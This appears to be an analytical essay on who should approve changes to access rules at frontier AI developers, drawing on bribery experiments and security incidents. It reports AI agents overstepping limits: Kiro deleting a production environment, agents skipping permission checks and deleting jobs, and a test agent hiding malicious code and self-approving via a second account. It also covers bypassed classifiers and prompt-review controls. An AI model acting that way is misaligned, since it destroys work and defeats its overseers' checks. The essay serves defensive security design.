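An attacker who holds two suitable accounts can still do anything that needs two people's agreement. Attackers who stay hidden longer have more time to find a second account. Stryker at first reported no malware, but on March 23 it said the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity. One account may be enough to do harm that doesn't need approval, such as reading files.

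### Dishonest colleagues

A dishonest administrator already has a working account and knows the approvers. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) describes an engineer who locked Messer's administrators out of the company's network in 2023. The attack came with a $750,000 extortion demand, and the engineer received 32 months in prison. If Messer had required a colleague's approval to remove administrators' access, the engineer would have had to deceive or recruit that colleague, or get around the requirement.

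Economists have studied recruitment in laboratory bribery games. They call the requirement that two people agree the "four-eyes principle", and it performed worse in these games than one might expect.

Schikora ran one such game with 192 participants in Munich (*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, 2011). A briber could send tokens to an official, and the experimenter tripled them. An official who accepted the bribe could do the briber a favor, which cost the official 4 tokens and the public 24. Participants played ten rounds with the same partners. In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two officials had to agree.

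With one official, 25% of possible deals ended in a favor. With two officials, 47% did when each was paid as much as the single official had been, and 42% did when the two had to split the bribe. If each of the two had independently gone along 25% of the time, both would have done so only about 6% of the time.

The officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could chat online for a minute. The favor required both officials to agree, so the honest official had a veto. In the sessions where the officials didn't split the bribe, they disagreed at first in 32% of deals, but 73% of those deals went through anyway. Only about 12% of the statements in the chats mentioned harm to other people.

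If every initial objection had held, 24% of deals would still have gone through, which is about the same as with one official. Persuasion therefore explains the increase, but the veto would have achieved little even without it. (Persuasion in early rounds may also have affected people's first choices in later ones.)

Other experiments suggest that it matters whether group members can talk to each other. In *Easier Together*, Verbel (2024) calls the evidence on group corruption mixed. Frank and colleagues (2015) found that groups of three offered and accepted more bribes than individuals did. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) required two bribers to agree before paying an official. In Verbel's summary, this made no difference when people played once and reduced bribery when they played repeatedly. Members of Frank's groups could talk to each other, but the pairs in the Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch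 experiment couldn't.

These studies also differ in other ways, so Horten (2018) directly tested whether talking matters in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*. In this student project at the University of Passau, 177 participants played a game and received snacks instead of money. Both versions of the game had two officials, but only one version let them chat before deciding.

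Without chat, individual officials accepted 50% of bribes, and both officials accepted the same bribe 25% of the time, as expected if they decided independently (0.5 × 0.5). With chat, individuals accepted 52%, and both accepted 41% of the time, compared with about 27% if they had decided independently. Talking barely changed how willing people were to take a bribe, but it helped them make the same choice. It also raised the share of bribes that both officials rejected, from 25% to 38%.

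Requiring more votes can make people more willing to do wrong. For *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) recruited 4,680 people online and put them in groups of three. Each group voted on whether to take $1.50 meant for a children's charity and split it equally. The table shows the results when everyone voted at the same time without talking. The last two columns are calculated from the voting shares.

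| Votes needed, out of 3 | People who voted to take the money | Chance that a group takes it | Chance if only 67% had voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 73% | 82% | 75% |
| 3 | 79% | 49% | 30% |

A higher approval threshold still protected the charity, but less than it would have if people's willingness had stayed the same. The increase from 67% to 73% could be due to chance, while the one from 67% to 79% probably isn't.

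Feess and colleagues also looked at people who knew their own vote would decide the outcome. Of these, 49% voted to take the money when one vote was enough, 63% when two were needed and 78% when all three were needed. When random draws replaced the other two members' votes, the 78% fell to 67%. People seem to feel less responsible when somebody else could have prevented the harm.

Verbel's own experiment comes closer to a requester and an approver, because one person proposes the wrongdoing and another agrees to it. An official could gain 20 tokens at a third person's expense, either by acting alone or by accepting a bribe from somebody who would also gain 20. The payoffs were the same, but officials were 9 percentage points more likely to accept a bribe than to act alone. That figure applies to officials who had been offered a bribe, so joint corruption still required somebody willing to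 offer one.

The percentages from these games probably don't apply to system administrators. Schikora's participants earned about €14 on average, while an administrator who helps steal model weights risks prison. The officials in the games also knew they were taking a bribe, but a dishonest administrator can deceive an approver by inventing a good reason for a request. The games don't measure how often an approver would detect the lie.

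The games also gave honest players no way to report a partner. At a company, an administrator who asks the wrong colleague to join a theft may be reported and fired. Fear of being reported could prevent more misuse than the approver's vote does, and if so, the games understate the value of a second approver.

A second person's approval may be a weaker check on access-rule changes when the two people can discuss the change and both gain from approving it. Medical Xpress (2015) reported a similar result from a study of cheating in pairs. People cheated most when partners shared the profits equally, and less when either partner had less to gain from lying.

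### Honest mistakes

An honest requester doesn't try to deceive or recruit the approver, so catching a mistake depends on the approver's attention and skill. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending, went down for about 13 hours in one region in mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the Financial Times reported that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

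Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, rather than AI, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives the newspaper's version, in which the AI tools had operator-level permissions and no mandatory peer review. An account in the AI Incident Database adds that a human engineer would typically have needed a colleague's approval for such a change, but Kiro's actions didn't trigger that requirement.

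In either version, the role allowed more than it should have. A second person could have caught this when somebody set up the role, or could have stopped the deletion just before it happened. Amazon's new requirement may do neither, because a reviewer can agree that an engineer needs production access without seeing what the engineer, or the engineer's AI tool, will do with it. Approval for one exact command, as in Snowflake's feature, would at least show the reviewer that the command deletes something.

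The outage shows that a mistake got through without review, but not that a reviewer would have caught it. Amazon's statement gives no figures for what peer review has caught since. As a somewhat different remedy, Amazon's retail business requires more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The reviewer must therefore be more experienced, not just a second person.

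An approver may have the skill to find a mistake and still not look for it, like the supervisor in Bartsch's "exception mode" study. Not checking can also bring a social reward. In an experiment by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023), people could cheat when reporting their own performance, and a leader could check the reports. People saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. The experiment involved cheating rather than faulty edits, but teammates might similarly think less of an administrator who questions their every request.

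Adding reviewers helps less if they all miss the same mistakes. Suppose that out of 100 faulty edits, 60 contain an obvious mistake and 40 a subtle one, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones. The first reviewer catches 58. Of the 42 left, 36 are subtle, so a second reviewer with the same skills catches only about nine more. A specialist who could spot half of the subtle mistakes would catch at least 18.

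Reviewers may also be less careful when they know somebody else is checking. A lone reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes misses 40%. If each of two reviewers catches only 35%, together they miss 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, which is slightly worse than the lone reviewer.

### When approvers fail together

Stolen accounts, dishonest colleagues and honest mistakes all become more dangerous when the same thing can defeat both people. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of taking over any particular administrator's account. If the two takeovers are independent, the chance of getting both accounts is

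0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Now add a 0.2% chance of an event that exposes both accounts at once. The total becomes

0.002 + 0.998 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0021, or 0.21%

The shared cause makes a double takeover 21 times more likely. Requiring a second account still cuts the risk from about 1% to 0.21%, but that is a fivefold reduction instead of a hundredfold one. Requiring a third account that the same event would expose lowers the risk only to 0.20%, whereas halving the chance of the shared event lowers it to 0.11%.

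Both approvals can fail together if the two administrators rely on the same supplier. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a state-backed group used an AI agent to speed up an attack through the software company ConnectWise, then abused application credentials across many Microsoft 365 environments. Both approvals can also fail together if one identity administrator can reset both people's passwords.

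The Stryker sequence is worse than a shared cause because the first account could create the second. If an attacker with one account can always create an approver account, the chance of getting both accounts is the same as the chance of getting the first, 1%, and the second approval adds no protection against that attacker.

Two approvers are therefore independent safeguards against account theft only if no single login service, supplier or administrator can expose both accounts. AWS advises keeping the approval team in a separate organization, which is meant to provide part of this independence.

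To guard against dishonesty, the approver should gain nothing from the request and preferably shouldn't be a close friend of the requester. Irlenbusch, Mussweiler and colleagues (2020) found that similarity between people increases collaborative cheating. Letting the requester choose the approver also weakens the check. If one of five approvers would agree to anything, a requester who can choose will always find that person, whereas random assignment selects them only 20% of the time.

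To catch mistakes, by contrast, the approver should have knowledge that the requester lacks, and the two should usually talk, because discussing an edit is a good way to discover effects the requester didn't intend. But conversation also gives a dishonest requester a chance to persuade an honest approver. As a reasonable compromise, approvers can record a first answer privately and then discuss the request. If the first answer was "no", someone outside the discussion should have to agree before the change goes ahead. Schikora's officials also started with private choices, but an objector could drop the objection without anyone else's agreement.

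### Data that would settle the question

A company could measure *d* for mistakes by planting harmless faulty edits among real requests, much as security teams send fake phishing emails to staff. It would randomly assign each planted edit to one approver or two, then count how many the approvers caught under each arrangement. It could test deception in the same way by having a colleague submit requests with a plausible but false reason.

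The main difficulty is the number of planted mistakes required. Suppose one approver catches 60% of planted mistakes and two catch 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the company would need about 150 planted mistakes for each arrangement. At one a week, planting all 300 would take nearly six years, so several companies would have to pool their results. Planting them more often would be faster, but approvers who expect a test every day would read more carefully than usual.

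The most useful evidence about stolen accounts would come from investigations of real attacks. Investigators could record how many accounts the attackers held when they did the damage, how they got each one, and whether an approval requirement hindered them. If most attackers who take over one administrator's account get a second within hours, companies should spend more on separating the accounts than on raising the approval threshold.

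## Which rule changes at a frontier developer need the higher bar

Approvers get less careful when they see too many requests, so a company has to decide which rule changes need the strictest approval. Supporters of stronger approval would include more changes than supporters of fixed limits or fast correction would.

Frontier developers have published a fair amount about who approves access to model weights but much less about who approves changes to the access rules.

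### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, an internal service that sends each access request to the approvers named in a stored policy. A policy can be strict or flexible, depending on what it protects. Access to storage that holds model weights needs multi-party approval, and access to sensitive resources expires unless somebody renews it.

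An AccessManager policy is an access rule, so anyone who can edit one has the same power that line 4 gives the storage administrator. OpenAI didn't say who could edit the policies, but it did require multi-party approval to merge code into the branch it deploys to its infrastructure. If the policies were part of that code, one person couldn't change them alone, but one administrator might have been able to change them if AccessManager had a separate settings page.

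OpenAI's software also enforced the expected configuration, usually several times a day. This could catch someone who loosened a setting by hand, but not someone who changed the expected configuration itself. The company allowed exceptions with "appropriate compensating controls" but didn't explain who could grant them.

OpenAI tightened security on its research systems in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the change to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’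 Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it also tightened network access and permissions across its research systems. For its more capable models, OpenAI listed isolated testing environments, restricted access to tools and stronger encryption of the weights. Most of these measures reduce access, and how long they last depends on who can restore it when a deadline approaches.

According to Anthropic's policy history (2026), the company had a nonbinding plan in October 2024 to define all new production infrastructure in code and have its security team review infrastructure changes. Companies often keep cloud access rules in such code, so the review could have covered changes to many of them.

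Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that by May 2025, employees needed a second person's approval to access weights, as the company had proposed in its early security post, and a physical security key. For code repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic required "additional reviews on some changes". It used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Anthropic was therefore already sorting changes by sensitivity, but it didn't publish which changes needed additional reviews or how many reviewers they required.

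That same month, Anthropic removed "sophisticated insiders" from the list of attackers that this security standard had to stop. It defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. That definition covers every member of "weights-readers". Anthropic reasoned that the few employees who might be able to steal a model didn't change the overall risk much, because the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Even a company that accepts this reasoning needs protection against an administrator's mistake or stolen account.

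Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, a July update to the version 3.0 rewrite from February. The board must approve changes to the policy document, but not changes to the protections described in Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic can report those changes after making them, generally in the next Risk Report (the reports come out every three to six months). It promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The policy also includes a plan to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including insiders, which is close to what supporters of fast correction want.

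Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten controls that protect model weights. They include second-person approval, which also covers other sensitive resources, and a guardrail policy that stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. Anthropic doesn't state publicly who can change either control, though it removed, for public safety reasons, part of the entry on second-person approval. The August report also lists ten controls, and Anthropic withheld caveats on six of them without saying which, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

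Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weak points would help attackers. But a company could disclose that changing an approval rule takes at least as many people as approving a request under it, without revealing who they are.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, described a security level at which, with rare exceptions, nobody outside the core research team could access model weights on their own. It didn't specify who would grant the exceptions.

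### Eleven months without a safeguard

Anthropic uses classifiers, AI models that monitor conversations, to block help with biological weapons. It first released a model with these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

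The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never received conversations that the classifiers would have flagged. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out the kind of attacker the classifiers were meant to stop.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the contractors' side of the saved conversations. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from people deliberately testing the models' defenses. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

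Whether stronger approval would have prevented the gap depends on how the platforms came to have the flag. If an engineer asked to add it, the approver would have seen a harmless-sounding request to mark a company platform as internal. To spot the problem, the approver would have needed to know that "internal" would cover 50,000 outsiders and that the flag also stopped the logging. As late as February 2026, Anthropic's own risk assessors didn't consider the platforms as a source of risk. A second or third approver with the same assumptions would probably have missed the problem too. Approvers would have had a better chance if the request had shown how many people it covered and which logs it would turn off.

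Alternatively, the platforms may have had the flag before the classifiers existed. In that case, nobody would have requested an exemption from the classifiers, so an approver would have had nothing to reject. The exemption would have begun when Anthropic introduced the classifiers and let the old flag bypass them. To catch this, a company would have to apply each new safeguard to everyone by default and make every group that wants an exemption ask again.

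An expiry date would have helped in either case. If the exemption had lapsed every 90 days, somebody would have had to renew it three times before April 2026. At a steady rate of about 12 million exchanges a month, the first lapse would have come after about 36 million exchanges instead of 133 million. People can renew an exemption out of habit, but each renewal at least gives somebody a reason to ask who uses the platform.

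If a fixed limit in the software had prevented any single flag from turning off both a safeguard and its logging, the classifiers could have kept recording the conversations they would have blocked. Reviewers might then have noticed within days that the platforms had no blocking. As it was, Anthropic could investigate only because it still had the raw transcripts.

The gap also made a separate failure worse. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a platform to get an API key, a credential that lets a program use a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. A narrower exemption would have limited what the contractors could do with the key, though no approval rule would have stopped them, since they didn't ask anyone.

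### Grok's prompts

In 2025, employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made unauthorized changes to the system prompt, the text that its chatbot Grok receives before each conversation. The access rule here is the requirement that somebody review each edit. Editing the prompt isn't a rule change, because it doesn't alter anyone's access. The most important question is who can avoid or remove the review requirement.

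In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said on X that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. xAI removed the instruction.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt for the Grok account that replies to posts on X. The account began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said on X the next day that the change was unauthorized and that someone had circumvented its existing code review. It promised a 24-hour monitoring team and additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

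Mandatory review might well have stopped the February edit, since the employee seems to have meant no harm and only failed to ask first. Requiring a second or third reviewer would not have stopped the May edit, because whoever made it avoided the first. One person may have been able to bypass a process that required at least two. xAI needed to close that bypass and require strong approval for any change that would reopen it, such as letting an account publish prompts without review. One reviewer could then be enough for ordinary edits.

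Fast correction worked better for Grok than for the contractor platforms. Grok's replies were public, so users noticed the strange ones within hours, whereas a missing classifier doesn't produce anything strange for users to report. Publishing the prompts helps only if the published copy matches the live one, and someone who can get an edit past the reviewers may also be able to leave the published copy unchanged.

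A review rule that covers only the prompt file can also miss changes made elsewhere. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed a code update that had given the bot unwanted instructions. The review requirement should therefore cover any code that can alter the prompt.

### Loosening and tightening

A company can avoid much of the delay from stronger approval by requiring it only for changes that loosen access. Let *C* be the set of groups of people who could open a system before a change, and *C*′ the set who could open it afterward. The change is a tightening if

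*C*′ ⊆ *C*

which means that every group that can get in afterward could already get in before. Any other change loosens access for somebody.

Raising the approval threshold for the weights store from one to two tightens access because some groups of people who could get in together lose access and no new group gains it. Deleting line 2 loosens access because each reader can then get in alone. Replacing one approver with another also counts as loosening, even though the number of approvers stays the same, because a reader and the new approver can now get in together.

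The definition doesn't cover changes to logging, since turning off a log doesn't let anyone new into the store. A company should therefore also count any reduction in logging, alerts or safeguards as a loosening. It shouldn't classify an edit by whether it adds or removes text, because deleting a denial can loosen access, and so can adding a name to an exemption list.

Loosening and tightening access should be treated differently because delay affects them differently. Taking a day to approve a loosening usually loses somebody a day's work, while taking a day to approve a tightening may let an intruder keep a stolen account for that day. One person should therefore be able to suspend an account immediately, but restoring it should need somebody else's agreement, because otherwise an intruder could undo the suspension.

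Tightening access can still do serious damage. The Messer engineer who locked out the company's other administrators was only removing access. To prevent this, the software could limit how many approvers one person can suspend. Under a 3-of-5 rule, for example, one person acting alone could suspend two approvers but would need approval to suspend a third. The company needs a similar limit for administrators.

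It must also be possible to loosen a rule through the proper route. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi argues that the bar for changing the risk thresholds in AI companies' safety policies should be much higher than it is, especially when a company wants the change because of something about to happen. But he adds that if companies could never relax a rule, they could never risk making one strict. Administrators will likewise hesitate to tighten an access rule if they expect to wait months to reverse the change. A company could add a waiting period for requests to loosen a safeguard shortly before a product launch, when people are most likely to find reasons for doing so.

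### A worked example

Suppose a frontier developer sorts its rule changes into three tiers:

- **Strict:** at least two people besides the requester approve the change before it takes effect. If opening the affected system takes more people than that, so does the change.
- **Standard:** one qualified colleague approves it before it takes effect.
- **Light:** it takes effect immediately and the software alerts the system's owners. A loosening reverses itself after a day unless one of them signs off, while a tightening stays until somebody reviews it.

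The tiers and numbers below are illustrative.

| Change | What it could expose or damage | Direction | Can the company undo the harm? | Times a year | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the approval requirement from the weights store | Every model in the store | Loosens | No, once somebody copies a model | 1 | Strict |
| Add a person to "weights-approvers" | Every model in the store | Loosens | No, once somebody copies a model | 4 | Strict |
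| Turn off a sensitive system's logs or keep them for less time | Evidence of misuse | Loosens | No, the missing records are lost | 5 | Strict |
| Exempt a whole platform from a safeguard | Dangerous help for everyone using it | Loosens | Partly | 2 | Strict |
| Let AI agents skip permission checks on a sensitive computing cluster | Everything the agents can reach | Loosens | Partly, from backups | 8 | Strict |
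| Exempt one vetted customer from one safeguard for 90 days, with logging on | Dangerous help for that customer | Loosens | Partly | 100 | Standard |
| Let a role overwrite a shared dataset as well as read it | The dataset | Loosens | Yes, from saved versions | 150 | Standard |
| Restore a suspended account | Whatever the account can reach | Loosens | Depends on the account | 30 | Standard |
| Suspend an account that looks stolen | One person's work | Tightens | Yes | 40 | Light |
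| Set up a new project's storage from an approved template | That project's files | Loosens | Mostly | 660 | Light |
| Let an AI agent run one more command in a sealed test environment | The test environment | Loosens | Yes | 1,000 | Light |

The company sorts a change by checking the following in order:

1. If the change only tightens access and leaves enough approvers and administrators, it is light.
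2. If it could expose something the company can't get back, do widespread harm, or hide later misuse, it is strict.
3. If it is small, easy to reverse and frequent, it is light.
4. Everything else is standard.

How often a change is made should be considered late in choosing its approval tier, because frequency shouldn't make a dangerous change easier to approve. If engineers need to turn off a sensitive system's logs every day, the company should find and fix the cause. Approval for creating a new project's storage can be light because somebody has already reviewed the template. Editing the template would affect hundreds of later projects, so it belongs in a higher tier than using it.

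The approval required for a safeguard exemption should depend on the exemption's size. Anthropic grants vetted organizations targeted exemptions from certain classifiers and continues to monitor their use. One approver can reasonably be enough for a narrow exemption like this. Exempting a platform with 50,000 users needs a stricter process, even if an engineer makes both changes by setting the same flag.

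The right tier for restoring an account also depends on whose account it is. Restoring a suspended weights approver's account has the same effect as adding an approver, so it should be in the strict tier.

There are 2,000 changes in the table, of which 20 are strict, 280 standard and 1,700 light. Suppose a strict change takes each of two approvers an hour, a standard change takes one approver 15 minutes, and a light change takes three minutes to check afterward. The yearly total is

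(20 × 2) + (280 × 0.25) + (1,700 × 0.05) = 40 + 70 + 85 = 195 hours

Putting all 2,000 changes through the strict process would take 4,000 hours, or about two people's full-time work, if each approver spent an hour on every change, but they would probably start skimming instead.

Adding even one row to the strict tier can make approvers review changes much more often. With 20 strict changes a year, they see one every two or three weeks. If the company added the 150 dataset changes, approvers would see more than three a week, most of them harmless.

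A company can also pause changes when they arrive faster than people can check them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company froze changes to its training environments, the tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. These environments aren't access rules, but the problem was similar because staff were producing them faster than reviewers could vet them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, so adding a person after an automated check doesn't guarantee a better decision.

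### Permissions for AI agents

AI agents need many permissions, and companies are granting them more freely. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That level of access is now routine. If every new permission for an agent needed two approvers, developers would lose much of the time that agents save them.

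Asking a person about each command isn't a good substitute. According to Anthropic's February Risk Report, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, usually asks the user before running a command that isn't on the user's allowlist. Anthropic found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It thinks users have become less cautious because almost none of the commands they review are malicious. Most users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

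An agent's list of allowed commands is an access rule, and each user can edit their own. This is reasonable if the agent works in a sealed test environment, but riskier if it works on a cluster that holds model weights. The approval tier for changes to the list should therefore depend on what the agent can access.

Approval also fails when an agent gets permissions that nobody recently decided to give it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case where an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because nothing was monitoring it. The company has since added blocking controls that would very likely have prevented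 the agents from skipping the checks, and is building others to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

A fixed limit suits this case better than an approval requirement, because it applies to old instructions as well as new requests. The strict tier would then cover exceptions to the limit.

Giving an agent permission to create accounts that can become approvers should require the stronger approval, because the agent could then approve its own requests. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent hid malicious code inside a real bug fix that it proposed to an open-source project. It then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved.

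### Keeping changes in the right tier

Requesters have an incentive to make their changes look minor, so the software should assign the tier based on what a change does, not how the requester describes it. Any edit to the sorting rules that moves a type of change to a lower tier should itself require strict approval. Otherwise an administrator could reclassify removing the approval requirement as a light change and then remove the requirement alone.

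An administrator could also split a large change into small ones. Suppose an exemption needs strict approval if it covers more than 20 people and standard approval otherwise. Somebody who wants to exempt 100 people could make five requests for 20 people each. To prevent this, the software could count everybody exempted in the past 90 days toward the limit. The second request would then bring the total to 40 and require strict approval.

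### Where each view would draw the line

Supporters of stronger approval would probably put every loosening of a shared or sensitive system in the strict tier. In the worked example, this would add the standard changes to that tier, bringing it to 300 changes a year. The two approvers would spend 600 hours on them, compared with 110 hours under the three tiers. The benefit to the company would depend on how many bad changes two approvers catch that one colleague would miss.

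Supporters of fixed limits would have the software refuse the worst changes, so they would need strict approval mainly for editing the limits or granting exceptions. Supporters of fast correction would reserve strict approval for changes that could cause permanent loss or disable correction. The table shows how the three views might treat log settings and the changes on which they differ most.

| Change | Stronger approval | Fixed limits | Fast correction |
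|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt a whole platform from a safeguard | Two approvers | Refused if it covers outsiders or stops logging | One reviewer, with logging on and an expiry date |
| Let agents skip permission checks on a sensitive cluster | Two approvers | Refused | One reviewer, with live monitoring and backups |
| Let a role overwrite a shared dataset | Two approvers | The local administrator decides, within the limits | A teammate reviews it, with saved versions |
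| Turn off a sensitive system's logs | Two approvers | Refused, except through a strictly approved exception | Two approvers, because correction depends on logs |

All three views support strict control over log settings. They should also support it for the rule for the weights store and its list of approvers, because nobody can recover a stolen copy of the weights.

What happened on the contractor platforms is a reason to control safeguard exemptions with fixed limits and expiry dates rather than more approvers, since the danger was hard to see in the request, if there was a request at all. For shared datasets, fast correction is probably enough if the company keeps old versions where the people making the changes can't delete them. Agents on a sensitive cluster are harder to control this way because they can do a lot of damage before a person reads an alert, so a fixed limit with rare,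 strictly approved exceptions is safer.

A company that is unsure about the other changes could start with only a few types of change in the strict tier and record how often system owners reverse each type, and why. If they reverse 15 of 150 dataset changes because somebody gained too much access, a single reviewer is missing too many mistakes. The company could then try a better-qualified reviewer before adding a second. A type of change that causes permanent harm even once should move to the strict tier immediately.

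## Who should hold the power to approve

Each change in the strict tier needs at least two approvers besides the requester, and the company has to choose them. A good approver understands the change, gains nothing from it and answers in time. The approver should also be able to refuse the chief executive without losing their job, a condition that is hard for an employee to meet.

The ratings below are judgments rather than measurements.

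| Approver | Knowledge | Speed | Independence from the requester | Exposure to pressure from the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that owns the system | High | Minutes to hours | Low | High |
| Security team | High on attacks, lower on the project's needs | Hours, or minutes if on call | Moderate | High |
| Panel from separate reporting lines | Mixed | About a day | High | High, but several people have to give in |
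| Executives | Low on technical detail | Days | Moderate | Very high |
| Board or trust | Low | Days to weeks | High | Depends on who picks the members |
| Cloud provider | High on the platform, low on the reason for the change | Hours to days | High | Low, though the company is a customer |
| Auditor | Moderate | Weeks | High | Low to moderate, since the company usually pays |
| Government body | Low at first | Weeks | High | Low |

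The team that owns the weights store is most likely to notice that an edit would have unintended effects, but it also shares the requester's deadlines. The security team has less reason to want the edit, but it often holds powerful accounts, so somebody else should approve its requests.

Of the outside parties, a cloud provider could probably answer fastest, and Snowflake's support staff already decide some lockout cases. But a provider may have a conflict of interest, because it may partly own the company whose security changes it approves, compete with it, or both. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Amazon and Google both hold nonvoting shares in Anthropic. Both run large cloud businesses, and Google's models compete with Claude.

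A company choosing auditors could use the standards Anthropic has published for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. These reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or family, romantic or shared-housing ties to anyone who works there. Their income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days, which is reasonable for a long report but far too slow for most rule changes.

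### When the approver works for the requester

An engineer's approval adds little protection against a boss who is determined to make a change. Suppose the head of infrastructure wants to remove line 2 from the weights store's rule for a weekend, and the only other approver is an engineer on the same team. The log will show two names, but the head of infrastructure sets the engineer's pay and can give the approver's job to somebody else. The engineer might still catch a mistake, or phone to ask whether the request is real, which helps if a thief has taken over the boss's account.

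Choosing an approver from another team helps only against managers who don't oversee both the requester and the approver. If infrastructure and security both report to the chief technology officer, that officer can pressure both. All reporting lines normally meet at the chief executive, so a panel of employees can protect a company from any of its leaders except the chief executive.

To see how much an outsider could help, suppose that when the chief executive presses for a change, each employee on the panel gives in 70% of the time, an outsider gives in 10% of the time, and they all decide independently.

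| Approvals needed | Chance that the chief executive gets them |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 employees | 99.8% |
| 3 of 5 employees | 84% |
| 3 of 5, where one of the five is an outsider | 68% |
| 5 of 5 employees | 17% |
| 3 of 5 employees, and also one outsider | 8% |

Giving an outsider one of the five seats achieves little because the employees can outvote them. Requiring the outsider's agreement separately works better than requiring all five employees to agree, and it doesn't let one absent employee block the change.

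The percentages are invented, and people don't decide independently. An employee who knows two colleagues have refused will find it easier to refuse too. But a chief executive who can replace anyone who refuses will eventually get three approvals. Who can appoint and dismiss the approvers therefore matters at least as much as how many of them must approve.

### Anthropic's recommendation about chief executives

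The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of the February version of Anthropic's policy, says the company recommends that the industry's security protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive. The current version, 3.4, contains a similar but narrower recommendation.

Anthropic recommends that once AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, its developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access wouldn't get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy and "controls and/or monitoring" that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to get around that policy. A company could follow this advice by monitoring its chief executive, without any approval requirement.

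The recommendation is also for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to such recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan for the same threshold includes the AI searches of its logs but doesn't mention the chief executive.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, give final approval to each Risk Report and decide whether its assessment of the risks is adequate. They also propose policy changes to the board. Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy who the officer reports to. If the officer reports to the chief executive, the officer's approval has the same weakness as the engineer's.

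The policy handles complaints about the officer more carefully. Staff can report violations to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, they must also have the option of reporting it to a board member. The policy has no similar provision for complaints about the chief executive, although the board gets quarterly updates on reported violations.

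*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls for veto points among the technical staff as well. Technical staff would understand a rule change better than directors would, but they would need protection from dismissal to veto their own chief executive.

### Proposals from Forethought and Apollo Research

Forethought counts the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, along with heads of state and military officials. It calls its proposed rules preliminary and says it is significantly uncertain which would work best.

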